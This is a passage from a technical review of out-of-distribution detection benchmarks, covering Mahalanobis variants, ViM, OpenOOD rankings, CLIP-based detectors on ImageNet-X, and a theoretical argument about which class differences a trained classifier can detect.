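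Ren and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the foreign set. The 120 directions with the largest variance separated known from foreign images. The many other directions did not, yet they contributed a large share of the total distance. Subtracting $M_0$ reduced their contribution to almost nothing and raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. On simulated data whose classes differ in only one direction, plain Mahalanobis scored 83.13% and the relative version 100%. These results support the noise mechanism well, at least for that network. Ren and colleagues also conjecture that the first 120 directions carry what distinguishes the classes in meaning, while the rest hold features common to all images.

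OpenOOD's results suggest that the fix isn't specific to near classes. The table shows the gain over plain Mahalanobis in AUROC points.

| ID dataset | Gain on near sets | Gain on far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 21.6 | 12.1 |

The gain is larger on near sets every time, as the mechanism would imply if near images differ from known ones in fewer directions. But a gain of 12 to 13 points on far sets is also large, because plain Mahalanobis does badly on most of these tests.

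Fine-tuning a large pretrained network leaves less to fix in the plain Mahalanobis distance. With a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues got 94.42% for the plain version and 93.09% for the relative one. They suspect that fine-tuning leaves few feature directions that don't help distinguish classes. This may be why Mahalanobis did well in Fort and colleagues' experiments with fine-tuned transformers but badly in OpenOOD.

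Their results also qualify one of those earlier experiments. The pretrained DNA model for classifying bacteria scored 77.49% with Mahalanobis early in fine-tuning, before the classifier had finished learning. By the end of training, Ren and colleagues found 55.87% for plain Mahalanobis, 72.04% for the relative version and 72.02% for MSP. The evidence that pretraining helped Mahalanobis on unseen bacteria therefore depends on stopping fine-tuning at the right time, though the evidence that it helped MSP is sounder.

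*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) offers separate evidence that the covariance matrix is the weak point. Its method adjusts the covariance and leaves the distance unchanged. On four near-OOD tests in OpenOOD with a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC from 68.78% to 79.83%.

### ViM and the part of the image the logits ignore

ViM has the largest change of rank in the table, from third on the far sets to 14th on the near sets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) designed it in *ViM* to use information that the last layer discards. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and, for ImageNet-1K, 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. A detector that uses only logits can't detect that an image is unusual in those directions.

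The method works as follows:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the last layer has no bias term.
2. Find the $D$ directions along which the training features are largest. Wang and colleagues use $D = 1000$ for networks with more than 1,500 features. These directions span the principal subspace.
3. For a new image, take the part $r(x)$ of its feature vector that lies outside this subspace. Its length $\lVert r(x)\rVert$ is the residual.
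4. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual. This puts it on the same scale as the logits.
5. Treat $\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert$ as the logit of an extra "unknown" class and compute that class's softmax probability.

The ranking is the same as that of a much simpler expression. If $v = \alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert$ and $F = \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$, the extra class has probability $e^v/(F+e^v)$, which rises and falls with $v - \log F$. With the sign reversed so that a high score means ID,

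$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)} - \alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert$$

ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for features that don't fit the training set's main directions. The penalty doesn't depend on class.

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on BiT, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet-1K. The entries are AUROC percentages, and the last column gives the average residual for each out-of-distribution dataset.

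| Foreign set | Energy | Residual alone | ViM | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 81.09 | 97.66 | 98.92 | 8.16 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 83.87 | 5.16 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 91.54 | 5.04 |
| iNaturalist plants | 84.47 | 76.76 | 89.30 | 4.65 |

Textures have by far the largest residual, and the residual alone nearly solves the task there. On the plants, it does worse than the energy score. Wang and colleagues explain that detecting an unknown plant requires fine distinctions between species, which a score that doesn't use class information can't capture.

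A photograph of a new class from ImageNet's own source should have a residual similar to those of in-distribution images, which would explain ViM's low rank on the near group. This is an inference from the pattern above, since neither paper reports residuals for SSB-hard or NINCO, but Wang and colleagues name small residuals as a limitation of ViM.

ViM's score on Textures may even be too high. Wang and colleagues removed the four patterns that overlap with ImageNet classes, but enough known objects remain that Bitterwolf and colleagues' count still implies a ceiling of 90%. To reach 98.92%, ViM must rank the images with known objects as more out-of-distribution than a random ImageNet photograph at least roughly 95% of the time. It seems to respond to close-ups of surfaces, whether or not the surface belongs to a known object.

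A detector's far average can depend heavily on one set. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists OpenOOD results for each far set with the ResNet-50. Plain Mahalanobis beats MSP by 7 points on Textures (89.80% against 82.43%) but loses to it by 25 on the plants (63.67% against 88.41%). Both sets are far and differ from ImageNet in content, yet the gap between the two detectors shifts more from one set to the other than in most of the changes between near and far.

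### The same foreign images with another network or other ID images

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the ImageNet-1K test with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Both classify ImageNet more accurately than the ResNet-50 (about 81% against 76%), but they were no better at detection overall. The order of the detectors changed considerably. Relative Mahalanobis did much better on the transformers, while ASH and ReAct, which led on the ResNet-50, fell sharply. The per-set results in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* give ASH a far average of 51.56% on ViT-B/16, little better than guessing, compared with 95.74% on the ResNet-50. KL matching stayed at about 88% on both models.

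Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc detectors were designed around convolutional networks. This is plausible for ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and keeps the largest. In a ResNet-50, those activations are never negative, and a small one means that a pattern is absent. A Vision Transformer's features can be positive or negative, so removing the small or negative ones may destroy information. Both tests use the same out-of-distribution images, so the meaning of those images does not explain why ASH performs worse on the Vision Transformer.

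Changing the ID images can reorder detectors too. In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, the ID test set also contains corrupted photographs, renditions such as paintings, and a second collection of ImageNet photographs. Detectors should accept all of these. The near AUROC of most detectors dropped by more than 10 points. Three of them have published scores in both settings for the same standard network:

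| Detector | Near AUROC, standard | Near AUROC, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 |

The order reverses, even though the OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO in both columns. Classification accuracy falls from 76% to 54% when the test includes the altered images, and MSP gives low scores to images the classifier gets wrong. With three detectors and gaps of about a point, this is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the larger reversal between MSP and GradNorm that Averly and Chao found when they changed which ID images count.

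Detector scores also depend on how the network was trained. Training a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes each training image with distorted copies of itself, raised ASH's near score from 78.17% to 82.16%, the highest that Zhang and colleagues recorded on ImageNet-1K. That 4-point gain exceeds the gap between first and tenth place in the main table. With PixMix, another augmentation technique, ReAct slightly overtook ASH on the near sets (79.12% against 78.92%). Krumpl and colleagues ran their 56 versions of ResNet-50 within the OpenOOD framework, and their results are another reason not to rely too heavily on one network's ranking.

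### Newer methods

OpenOOD has continued to add detectors. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's code page from June 2026, lists SCALE, NNGuide, AdaSCALE and NCI among the supported post-hoc detectors. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report results on OpenOOD's near and far groups.

Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, use the order of all the logits instead of only the largest. When a classifier recognises a husky, the runner-up is usually malamute and the last place usually goes to something like teapot. A foreign image may get a confident label but is less likely to reproduce the whole order. Their method first counts how often each class appears at each rank among correctly classified training images of class $c$. It then picks the single order $\pi$ that best fits those counts, with each class used at most once. Finally, it trains a new classifier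 to make that order probable:

$$P(\pi \mid f) = \prod_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{e^{f_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K-1}e^{f_{\pi_j}}}$$

Each factor is a softmax over the classes not yet placed, so the formula describes drawing the first-ranked class, then the second from the rest, and so on down to rank $K$. Training also uses the usual classification loss. At test time, the score penalises logits in the wrong order and logits that are unusually small for their rank.

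| ID dataset | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Near FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.21 | 93.19 | 31.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.67 | 83.63 | 52.59 |
| ImageNet-200 | 85.30 | 92.14 | 50.05 |

On ImageNet-200, RankOOD had the best near AUROC of the 21 methods in the paper's main comparison, slightly ahead of outlier exposure's 84.84%, and it needed no outlier images for training. It came sixth on the far sets, where ASH led, so the near and far leaders again differ. On CIFAR-100, MaxLogit's near AUROC (81.05%) was slightly better than RankOOD's, but its FPR@95 (55.47%) was worse.

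The headline 4.3% reduction in FPR@95 is relative. The rate fell from 52.30% to 50.05%, or 2.25 percentage points. Denipitiyage and colleagues also trained their networks for 300 to 500 passes through the data, whereas OpenOOD's standard classifiers were trained for 100. Vaze and colleagues showed that longer training alone can improve detection, so part of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from ranks. There is no ImageNet-1K result to compare with those of the nineteen detectors.

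*Don't Replace, Complement* uses ImageNet-1K. Its method, PLUS, adds a signal from a subspace of the features to an existing detector. The paper's MSP averages match OpenOOD's to two decimal places, so it almost certainly uses the same ResNet-50.

| Detector | Near AUROC | Near FPR@95 | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGuide + PLUS | 81.10 | 62.56 | 94.83 |
| Relative Mahalanobis + PLUS | 80.50 | 62.16 | 91.67 |
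| MDS++ (a newer Mahalanobis variant) + PLUS | 78.23 | 66.50 | 95.45 |
| ViM + PLUS | 77.37 | 67.50 | 94.80 |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour + PLUS | 75.31 | 70.50 | 94.14 |
| Mahalanobis + PLUS | 68.50 | 77.72 | 87.46 |
| MSP alone | 76.02 | 65.62 | 85.23 |

Compared with OpenOOD's scores for the plain versions, ViM gained 5.3 points on the near sets and 2.1 on the far sets, while relative Mahalanobis gained 3.5 on the near sets and 5.3 on the far sets. Relative Mahalanobis still ranks second of the six on the near sets and fifth on the far sets. On the near sets, NNGuide with PLUS scores about 3 points higher than ASH did on this network in OpenOOD's table, but a point lower than ASH on the network trained with AugMix. By FPR@95, plain MSP, which dates from 2016, beats four of the six improved detectors on the near sets.

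The averaging method can also change a detector's overall score. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that averaging within the near and far groups first, and then averaging the two results, gives equal weight to each group instead of each dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has two near datasets and four far ones, this choice changes the overall AUROC by more than a point, about the same as the gap between many detectors ranked next to each other.

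It is doubtful that the leaders on SSB-hard and NINCO would also lead on other hard tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its out-of-distribution images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, which removes most differences in source, and tests 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks. For every network, a score from the Mahalanobis family was either the best or within 2.3 points of the best. The weakest detectors were those that reshape activations or weights, a group that includes OpenOOD's leaders ASH and ReAct. No combination of detector and network achieved an FPR@95 below 64.4%.

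## ImageNet-X, which splits sibling classes to test vision-language models

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) introduced ImageNet-X in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*. All its images, ID and OOD, come from ImageNet-1K, so a detector can't separate them by source. Half of the 1,000 classes are ID and half are OOD, with WordNet siblings divided between the two. They built it for detectors that use CLIP, which have become hard to compare because they all score above 90% on the usual test sets of semantically distant classes.

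### How CLIP matches an image to a name

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vector of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dalmatian", and picking the class with the highest cosine similarity. Users can therefore change the classes without training by changing the list of names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines a detector as zero-shot if it uses no ID images at any stage.

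Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed the simplest of these detectors, maximum concept matching (MCM). With $s_i(x)$ for the similarity between image $x$ and the name of class $i$, and $K$ ID classes, the score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

This is MSP with similarities in place of logits. But CLIP's similarities vary little, typically from about 0.1 for a phrase that doesn't fit to 0.3 for one that does. Ming and colleagues set $\tau = 1$, which is large compared with these differences, so MCM, like MSP at a high temperature, measures how far the top value is above the average. As an invented example, suppose an image of a dalmatian has a similarity of 0.31 to its own name and 0.18 to the average name, a gap of 0.13. A Great Pyrenees, whose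 name isn't on the list, might have 0.28 for the closest breed and 0.17 on average, a gap of 0.11. MCM can tell the two apart only by the 0.02 difference between these gaps. The softmax still helps, since the FPR@95 on four distant test sets rose from 42.74% to 69.08% when Ming and colleagues used the top similarity alone on ImageNet-1K.

GL-MCM adds a similar score computed from patches of the image.

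### Giving foreign images something to match

An image of a Great Pyrenees would be easier to reject if the list included a phrase that matched it better than any ID class name. Five of the nine detectors that Noda and colleagues tested add such phrases, using quite different methods.

NegLabel adds 10,000 WordNet words and scores an image by the share of its softmax weight that goes to ID names. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, choose the words for their distance from the ID names. If $e_w$ is the vector of a candidate word and $e_k$ that of ID name $k$, the distance is

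$$d(w) = \text{5th percentile of } \{-\cos(e_w, e_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

and NegLabel keeps the words with the largest $d$. With 1,000 ID classes, $d$ is the distance to roughly the 50th-closest ID name. ImageNet-1K has 118 dog breeds, so the name of almost any other breed is probably close to more than 50 ID names, and NegLabel discards it. Jiang and colleagues intend this, since a word close to an ID class would also attract images of that class.

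EOE asks a large language model to suggest names of plausible foreign classes.

CLIPN trains a second text encoder for phrases such as "a photo without a dalmatian", because ordinary CLIP handles negation badly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, train it on captioned photographs, so that each image matches the negated captions of other images but not the negation of its own. For an image vector $f$ and class $j$, with $g_j$ for the ordinary phrase and $g_j^{\text{no}}$ for the negated one, the probability of "no" is

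$$p_j^{\text{no}} = \frac{e^{f\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{f\cdot g_j/\tau} + e^{f\cdot g_j^{\text{no}}/\tau}}$$

Noda and colleagues used the version called CLIPN-A, which shrinks the ordinary softmax probability $p_j$ of each class accordingly and gives the remainder to OOD:

$$p_{\text{OOD}} = 1 - \sum_j (1 - p_j^{\text{no}})\,p_j$$

If one breed has $p_j = 0.9$ but $p_j^{\text{no}} = 0.7$, that class alone contributes 0.63 to the OOD probability, so CLIPN-A can reject an image even when it resembles one ID class far more than any other.

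The remaining detectors learn their prompts from a few ID images, usually 16 per class. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors tuned to classify those images. LoCoOp also tunes its prompts on local features of the images. IDPrompt learns from random crops, and Noda and colleagues gave it only one image per class because training it takes a lot of computation.

NegPrompt, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts from CoOp's prompts and then learns several negative prompts for each class. Three losses shape these. The first spreads each ID image's similarity evenly over all negative prompts, so that none of them fits ID images particularly well. The second keeps each negative prompt close to the ordinary prompt of its class, and the third keeps the negative prompts of one class apart from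 one another. The score is MCM with the negative prompts added to the denominator:

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau} + \sum_j\sum_l e^{s^-_{jl}(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $s^-_{jl}$ is the similarity to the $l$-th negative prompt of class $j$. The second loss places NegPrompt's negatives right beside the ID classes, where sibling classes are likely to be, whereas NegLabel selects negatives far from the ID classes.

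### Splitting the families

Ming and colleagues had already tested CLIP on close classes, using ten ImageNet classes as ID and twenty similar ones as OOD, with pairs such as dog and wolf. MCM scored an AUROC of 98.71%, which left little room for comparing detectors. Noda and colleagues wanted many more classes, each with a guaranteed close relative.

ImageNet-X groups the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K by their immediate parent in WordNet, which gives 558 parents. It splits each parent's children into two halves, then combines the halves into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, with 25,000 images on each side. For example, the dalmatian is ID and the Great Pyrenees is OOD.

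A parent with a single child can't be split. If $s$ parents have one child each, the other $558 - s$ have at least two, so

$$s + 2(558 - s) \le 1000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \ge 116$$

At least 116 classes therefore have no sibling on the other side. The number is higher if any parent has more than two children, because each child beyond the second means one more parent with only one child. Noda and colleagues say that the totals balance, but not how they assigned these classes. An OOD class without siblings might still have a cousin among the ID classes, but the construction doesn't ensure it.

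Sibling classes don't always look alike. Few people would confuse a spotted, short-haired dalmatian with a large white Great Pyrenees. Noda and colleagues also report results for only one fixed split, whereas Ahmed and Courville had asked for many hold-out trials.

### The order on three tests

Noda and colleagues compared ImageNet-X with two conventional tests that use all 1,000 classes as ID. The common-OOD test combines iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the hard-OOD test combines SSB-hard and NINCO. The table gives AUROC in percent, with ranks in brackets.

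| Detector | ID images per class | Common-OOD | Hard-OOD | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 0 | 94.83 (1) | 70.44 (3) | 72.15 (8) |
| CLIPN-A | 0 | 93.76 (2) | 82.51 (1) | 77.08 (2) |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 93.49 (3) | 67.77 (5) | 73.74 (7) |
| EOE | 0 | 93.11 (4) | 67.85 (4) | 77.07 (3) |
| NegPrompt | 16 | 92.73 (5) | 76.91 (2) | 80.95 (1) |
| CoOp | 16 | 92.38 (6) | 67.54 (6) | 76.63 (4) |
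| GL-MCM | 0 | 92.08 (7) | 67.43 (7) | 75.36 (5) |
| MCM | 0 | 90.52 (8) | 63.72 (8) | 74.32 (6) |
| IDPrompt | 1 | 90.35 (9) | 60.43 (9) | 67.42 (9) |

Noda and colleagues don't report rank correlations between these three tests, but they can be calculated from the scores. The Spearman correlation is 0.85 between common-OOD and hard-OOD, 0.22 between common-OOD and ImageNet-X, and 0.63 between hard-OOD and ImageNet-X. Hard-OOD and ImageNet-X are both meant to test small semantic shifts, yet hard-OOD correlates more strongly with common-OOD, which uses semantically distant test sets, than with ImageNet-X.

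Nine detectors are too few to support strong conclusions about detectors in general. If two tests ranked nine detectors at random, a correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction would occur about one time in twenty, and the correlations with ImageNet-X are smaller than that, at 0.22 for common-OOD and 0.63 for hard-OOD. They also depend heavily on single detectors. Removing NegLabel raises them to 0.55 and 0.83, while removing IDPrompt, which ranks last on every test and learned from one image per class, lowers them to −0.12 and 0.48.

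Comparing pairs of related detectors is more informative than correlating whole rankings. NegLabel and EOE add negatives to MCM-style matching, and NegPrompt adds them to CoOp. The table shows the resulting gains in AUROC points.

| Negatives | Compared with | Common-OOD | Hard-OOD | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant WordNet words (NegLabel) | MCM | +4.3 | +6.7 | −2.2 |
| Names from a language model (EOE) | MCM | +2.6 | +4.1 | +2.8 |
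| Prompts learned beside the ID classes (NegPrompt) | CoOp | +0.4 | +9.4 | +4.3 |

Distant words help with plants and textures but hurt with sibling classes, while nearby prompts help with sibling classes and make almost no difference on the distant sets. This pattern would be expected if closeness of meaning caused the reversal, and it is better evidence than most other benchmarks provide. The pairs are not perfectly matched, because NegPrompt's ordinary prompts had twice as many training passes as CoOp's, and NegLabel and MCM use different phrasing.

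NegLabel's gain on hard-OOD also makes sense. SSB-hard tends to include general classes that may have no ID sibling, so words distant from the ID labels can still describe many of them.

### What else differs between the tests

ImageNet-X halves the number of ID class names, and that alone can change how detectors rank. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) drew random subsets of ImageNet's classes and found that MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. Having fewer names may also explain why eight of the nine detectors scored higher on ImageNet-X than on hard-OOD, even though ImageNet-X splits sibling classes between ID and OOD.

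NegLabel may also have been handicapped by its negative words, which Noda and colleagues took from earlier studies. If they used the published list for ImageNet-1K, those words were chosen to be far from all 1,000 classes, including the 500 that ImageNet-X treats as OOD. But choosing the words again for the 500 ID classes would probably change little. When de la Jara and colleagues repeated the selection for very different ID datasets, the resulting lists still shared 89.5% to 93.0% of their words with the ImageNet list. If about half of the dog breeds are ID, the 5th-percentile rule would also still exclude "Great Pyrenees", because it would be close to more than 25 of the 500 ID names.

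EOE may have had an advantage because its prompt depended on how close the out-of-distribution classes were to the in-distribution ones. Noda and colleagues asked the language model for broad outlier categories on common-OOD and for fine-grained ones on the other tests.

CLIPN-A's first place on hard-OOD is suspicious for a different reason. The method may lead partly because it rejects objects it should recognise. SSB-hard supplies about nine tenths of the images. At the contamination rate that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured for it, a perfect detector that treats contaminated images as ID would score about 81% on the pooled set, slightly less than CLIPN-A's 82.51%. The contamination estimate is uncertain by a few points, but CLIPN-A is surely not perfect on the clean images. If its AUROC on those were 90%, it would have to rank contaminated images as more OOD than ordinary ID images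 about 70% of the time to reach its reported score.

The underlying model may differ too. Wang and colleagues built CLIPN on a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, another large collection of captioned images. Noda and colleagues say they used OpenAI's CLIP for every method, but they took the "no" encoder from CLIPN, so either CLIPN-A's two encoders don't match or it ran on a different model from the other methods.

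### Sketches, wildlife and satellite images

Noda and colleagues added covariate shift in ImageNet-FS-X by applying the same class split to a second collection of ImageNet photographs, renditions such as illustrations and sculptures, and corrupted images. The ID and OOD sides both contain every style, so style doesn't indicate which side an image belongs to. In the full-spectrum test of OpenOOD v1.5, by contrast, only the ID side includes altered images.

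The other two datasets come from WILDS, a collection of data with naturally occurring shifts. iWildCam has photographs from wildlife camera traps, with 91 animal classes as ID. FMoW has satellite images of 62 types of building or land use, half of them ID. For both, Noda and colleagues picked the ID classes at random, not by closeness in meaning. They call the two tests Wilds-FS-X.

| Detector | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
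|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt | 80.95 | 75.14 | 57.62 | 56.33 |
| CLIPN-A | 77.08 | 69.81 | 61.60 | 55.89 |
| EOE | 77.07 | 71.76 | 62.71 | 55.45 |
| CoOp | 76.63 | 69.41 | 71.35 | 56.44 |
| GL-MCM | 75.36 | 70.79 | 72.46 | 52.85 |
| MCM | 74.32 | 68.83 | 76.42 | 52.80 |
| LoCoOp | 73.74 | 68.40 | 65.50 | 55.99 |
| NegLabel | 72.15 | 68.50 | 78.74 | 53.73 |
| IDPrompt | 67.42 | 62.28 | 60.18 | 51.37 |

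Every detector lost 4 to 7 points on ImageNet-FS-X, but the ranking hardly changed, and Noda and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the ranking on ImageNet-X. Altered images did change the ranking in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, possibly because that test alters only the ID images. Noda and colleagues also conclude that the change of style hurts detectors trained on a few ID images more than zero-shot detectors. Their averages barely support this, since the four few-shot detectors lost 5.9 points and the five zero-shot detectors lost 5.3, and the largest single loss was that of CLIPN-A, a zero-shot detector.

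On the wildlife photographs, NegPrompt drops from first to last, NegLabel rises from eighth to first, and the correlation with the ImageNet-X results is −0.43. CoOp and MCM use the same score and differ only in their prompts. CoOp's training raised classification accuracy on one part of the test from 7.63% to 40.79%, yet its AUROC was five points lower than MCM's. Noda and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes subtle differences between species harder to detect. Another explanation is that the OOD side includes all photographs with no animal in them. A detector can reject these without recognising any species, and some of NegLabel's 10,000 words may describe empty scenery well.

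All nine detectors are close to chance on the satellite images, between 51% and 56%. De la Jara and colleagues offer an explanation based on another satellite dataset, EuroSAT. Satellite images differ so much from the photographs CLIP's phrases usually describe that even ID images match no class name clearly, so the gap MCM measures between the top and average similarities contains almost no information. By contrast, when the ID classes are bird species, the top similarity alone separates ID from OOD almost perfectly. MCM loses that information by subtracting the average, so its FPR@95 is 23%, compared with 2% for MaxLogit.

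De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors with 17 ID datasets, and every detector had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one dataset. NegLabel's rate was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits. Replacing CLIP with another vision-language model changed which of five detectors was best on 7 of 13 datasets. A ranking of detectors on ImageNet-X therefore probably holds only for ImageNet-like photographs and for CLIP.

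### Classes that CLIP has seen before

CLIP's training images almost certainly include Great Pyrenees. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) treats such overlap as an information leak and recommends specialised test images, for instance from pathology. Ming and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a class as OOD if it is missing from the task's list, whether or not it appeared in the pretraining data. This definition is reasonable for sorting photographs into a fixed set of classes, but a detector that scores well on ImageNet-X may still fail to flag something absent from CLIP's training data.

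CLIP has presumably seen both the ID and OOD classes in each family, so prior exposure is unlikely to have distorted the comparison between them much. Prior exposure also did not make the task easy, since MCM scored only 74%. Similarly, Fort and colleagues found that CLIP did poorly on CIFAR until they supplied the names of the OOD classes.

Results on unfamiliar images are no easier to interpret, because CLIP also struggles to classify the ID images. On one task in *ICONIC-444*, CLIP classified only 20.34% of ID images correctly, and CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP is very poor at near-OOD detection on texture images, and that a small ResNet-18 trained on textures does far better.

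### Negative labels that name the answer

NegLabel's word list might contain the names of the OOD classes, which would let CLIP recognise them. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the list is large enough, and compare it to testing CLIP on classes that may have appeared in its pretraining data. They also found that, on four distant test sets, a detector given the name of every OOD class had an average AUROC of 96.88%, compared with 94.21% for NegLabel. On these sets, NegLabel's list evidently works nearly as well as the true names, either because it contains them or because it contains similar enough words.

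On ImageNet-X the problem is nearly the opposite, because NegLabel's selection rule removes most words that could name a sibling class. Adding them back is also risky. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that some negative words name subcategories of an ID class, and that CLIP tends to score the more specific label higher, so the detector rejects ID images. Newer methods still favour distant words. *TINS* (2026), for example, starts from WordNet words far from the ID classes, though it measures the distance to ID images instead of ID names.

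EOE is the detector most likely to benefit from naming the actual OOD classes in ImageNet-X, since a language model asked for classes resembling a dalmatian could well suggest other breeds. But it beat MCM there by only 2.8 points, about the same as its gain on common-OOD, and NegPrompt did better without naming any OOD class. Testing CLIP with the names of all 500 OOD classes would show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from missing names and how much from CLIP confusing sibling classes even when it has both names.

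## ImageNet Dogs, where a class can be too close to detect

The Great Pyrenees is OOD in ImageNet-X because the classifier's labels distinguish dog breeds but don't include this one. If the classifier had only one label, "dog", for all breeds, the same photograph would show a known class. Long, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that benchmark designers have no agreed rule for such cases, so some benchmarks include OOD images that a classifier cannot detect. By their reasoning, an unseen breed is a fair test for an ImageNet-1K classifier, which learned many breeds, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a single dog class.

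They worked out which differences between images a trained classifier can respond to, then tested this by training networks on the same dog images with coarse and fine labels.

### The directions a linear classifier uses

Suppose each input is a list of numbers, and the inputs of class $i$ form a round Gaussian cloud, of the same size for every class, around a mean $\mu_i$. Long and colleagues define the Semantic Difference Space as the set of directions one can build from the differences between class means:

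$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \mu_2-\mu_3,\ \ldots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

With $k$ classes, the semantic space has at most $k-1$ dimensions. The covariate space consists of the directions orthogonal to it, along which all classes have the same mean. The labels therefore determine which differences count as semantic. For example, an image's background is a covariate for an object classifier but not for a scene classifier.

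The central result is that a linear classifier trained to convergence ignores the covariate space. Its logit for class $i$ is $w_i \cdot x$. Choose axes so that each lies either inside $\mathcal{S}$ or at right angles to it, and let $x_j$ be the coordinate along an axis outside $\mathcal{S}$. The gradient of the training loss for the weight on that coordinate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_i(x) - \mathbb{1}[y=i])\,x_j\big] + \lambda w_{ij}$$

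where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The argument then has four steps:

1. The coordinate $x_j$ is independent of the label $y$, so the label term contributes only the average of $x_j$ divided by $k$.
2. If the classifier predicts every class equally often on average, that contribution cancels, and the expectation reduces to the covariance between $p_i(x)$ and $x_j$.
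3. A positive weight makes $p_i$ rise with $x_j$, and a negative weight makes it fall, so the covariance has the same sign as the weight.
4. Both terms of the gradient now have the sign of the weight. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, towards zero, and weight decay ensures that it gets there.

Training removes any weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the label, because such a weight only adds noise to the logit. So if two groups of inputs differ only in the covariate space, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both, and no score computed from those outputs can separate the groups, however far apart they are.

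Long and colleagues illustrate this with four known classes in four dimensions. The class means are $(\pm2, \pm2, 2, 2)$, so only the first two coordinates belong to $\mathcal{S}$. They applied a random rotation so that the classifier's inputs would not reveal this, then tested one known class against a foreign one. The foreign class had the same first two coordinates as the known class in half of the tests and was halfway between two known classes in the other half. The entries are AUROC percentages for MSP.

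| Last two coordinates of the foreign class | No shift in $\mathcal{S}$ | Shift in $\mathcal{S}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the known classes | 51.6 | 78.4 |
| One reversed | 51.4 | 78.6 |
| Both reversed | 50.5 | 79.5 |

The first entry is a control, because its foreign class is identical to the known one. Energy and GradNorm showed the same pattern, scoring about 50% in the first column and 73% to 75% in the second.

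In the bottom row, where both coordinates are reversed, the two clouds are 5.7 standard deviations apart, so a detector that used the inputs directly could have reached an AUROC above 99.9%. Long and colleagues excluded feature-based detectors for this reason. The result therefore limits scores computed from the classifier's outputs, and it limits feature-based scores only if the network's features have also lost the information that separates the clouds.

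### Where the proof stops

This proof depends heavily on the clouds being round and equal. Suppose a classifier has to tell black dogs from grey ones, and the class means don't differ in lighting. Lighting changes how dark a coat looks, so a good classifier still has to take it into account. This can't happen in the model of Long and colleagues, because the coordinates vary independently of one another within each class, but it is common in photographs, so a real classifier may respond to directions outside $\mathcal{S}$.

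Long and colleagues also extend the result to nonlinear models. There they define the space as the set of input variables on which the true labels depend, and they bound the model's sensitivity to any other variable $c_j$:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}\right| \le \frac{4\varepsilon}{p_m\,P\,k_\Delta\,(b-a)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the training loss, and $k_\Delta$ is a constant that relates the loss to the size of the model's errors. The bound applies to a region with probability $P$, in which $c_j$ runs from $a$ to $b$ with probability density at least $p_m$. The sensitivity approaches zero as the loss does.

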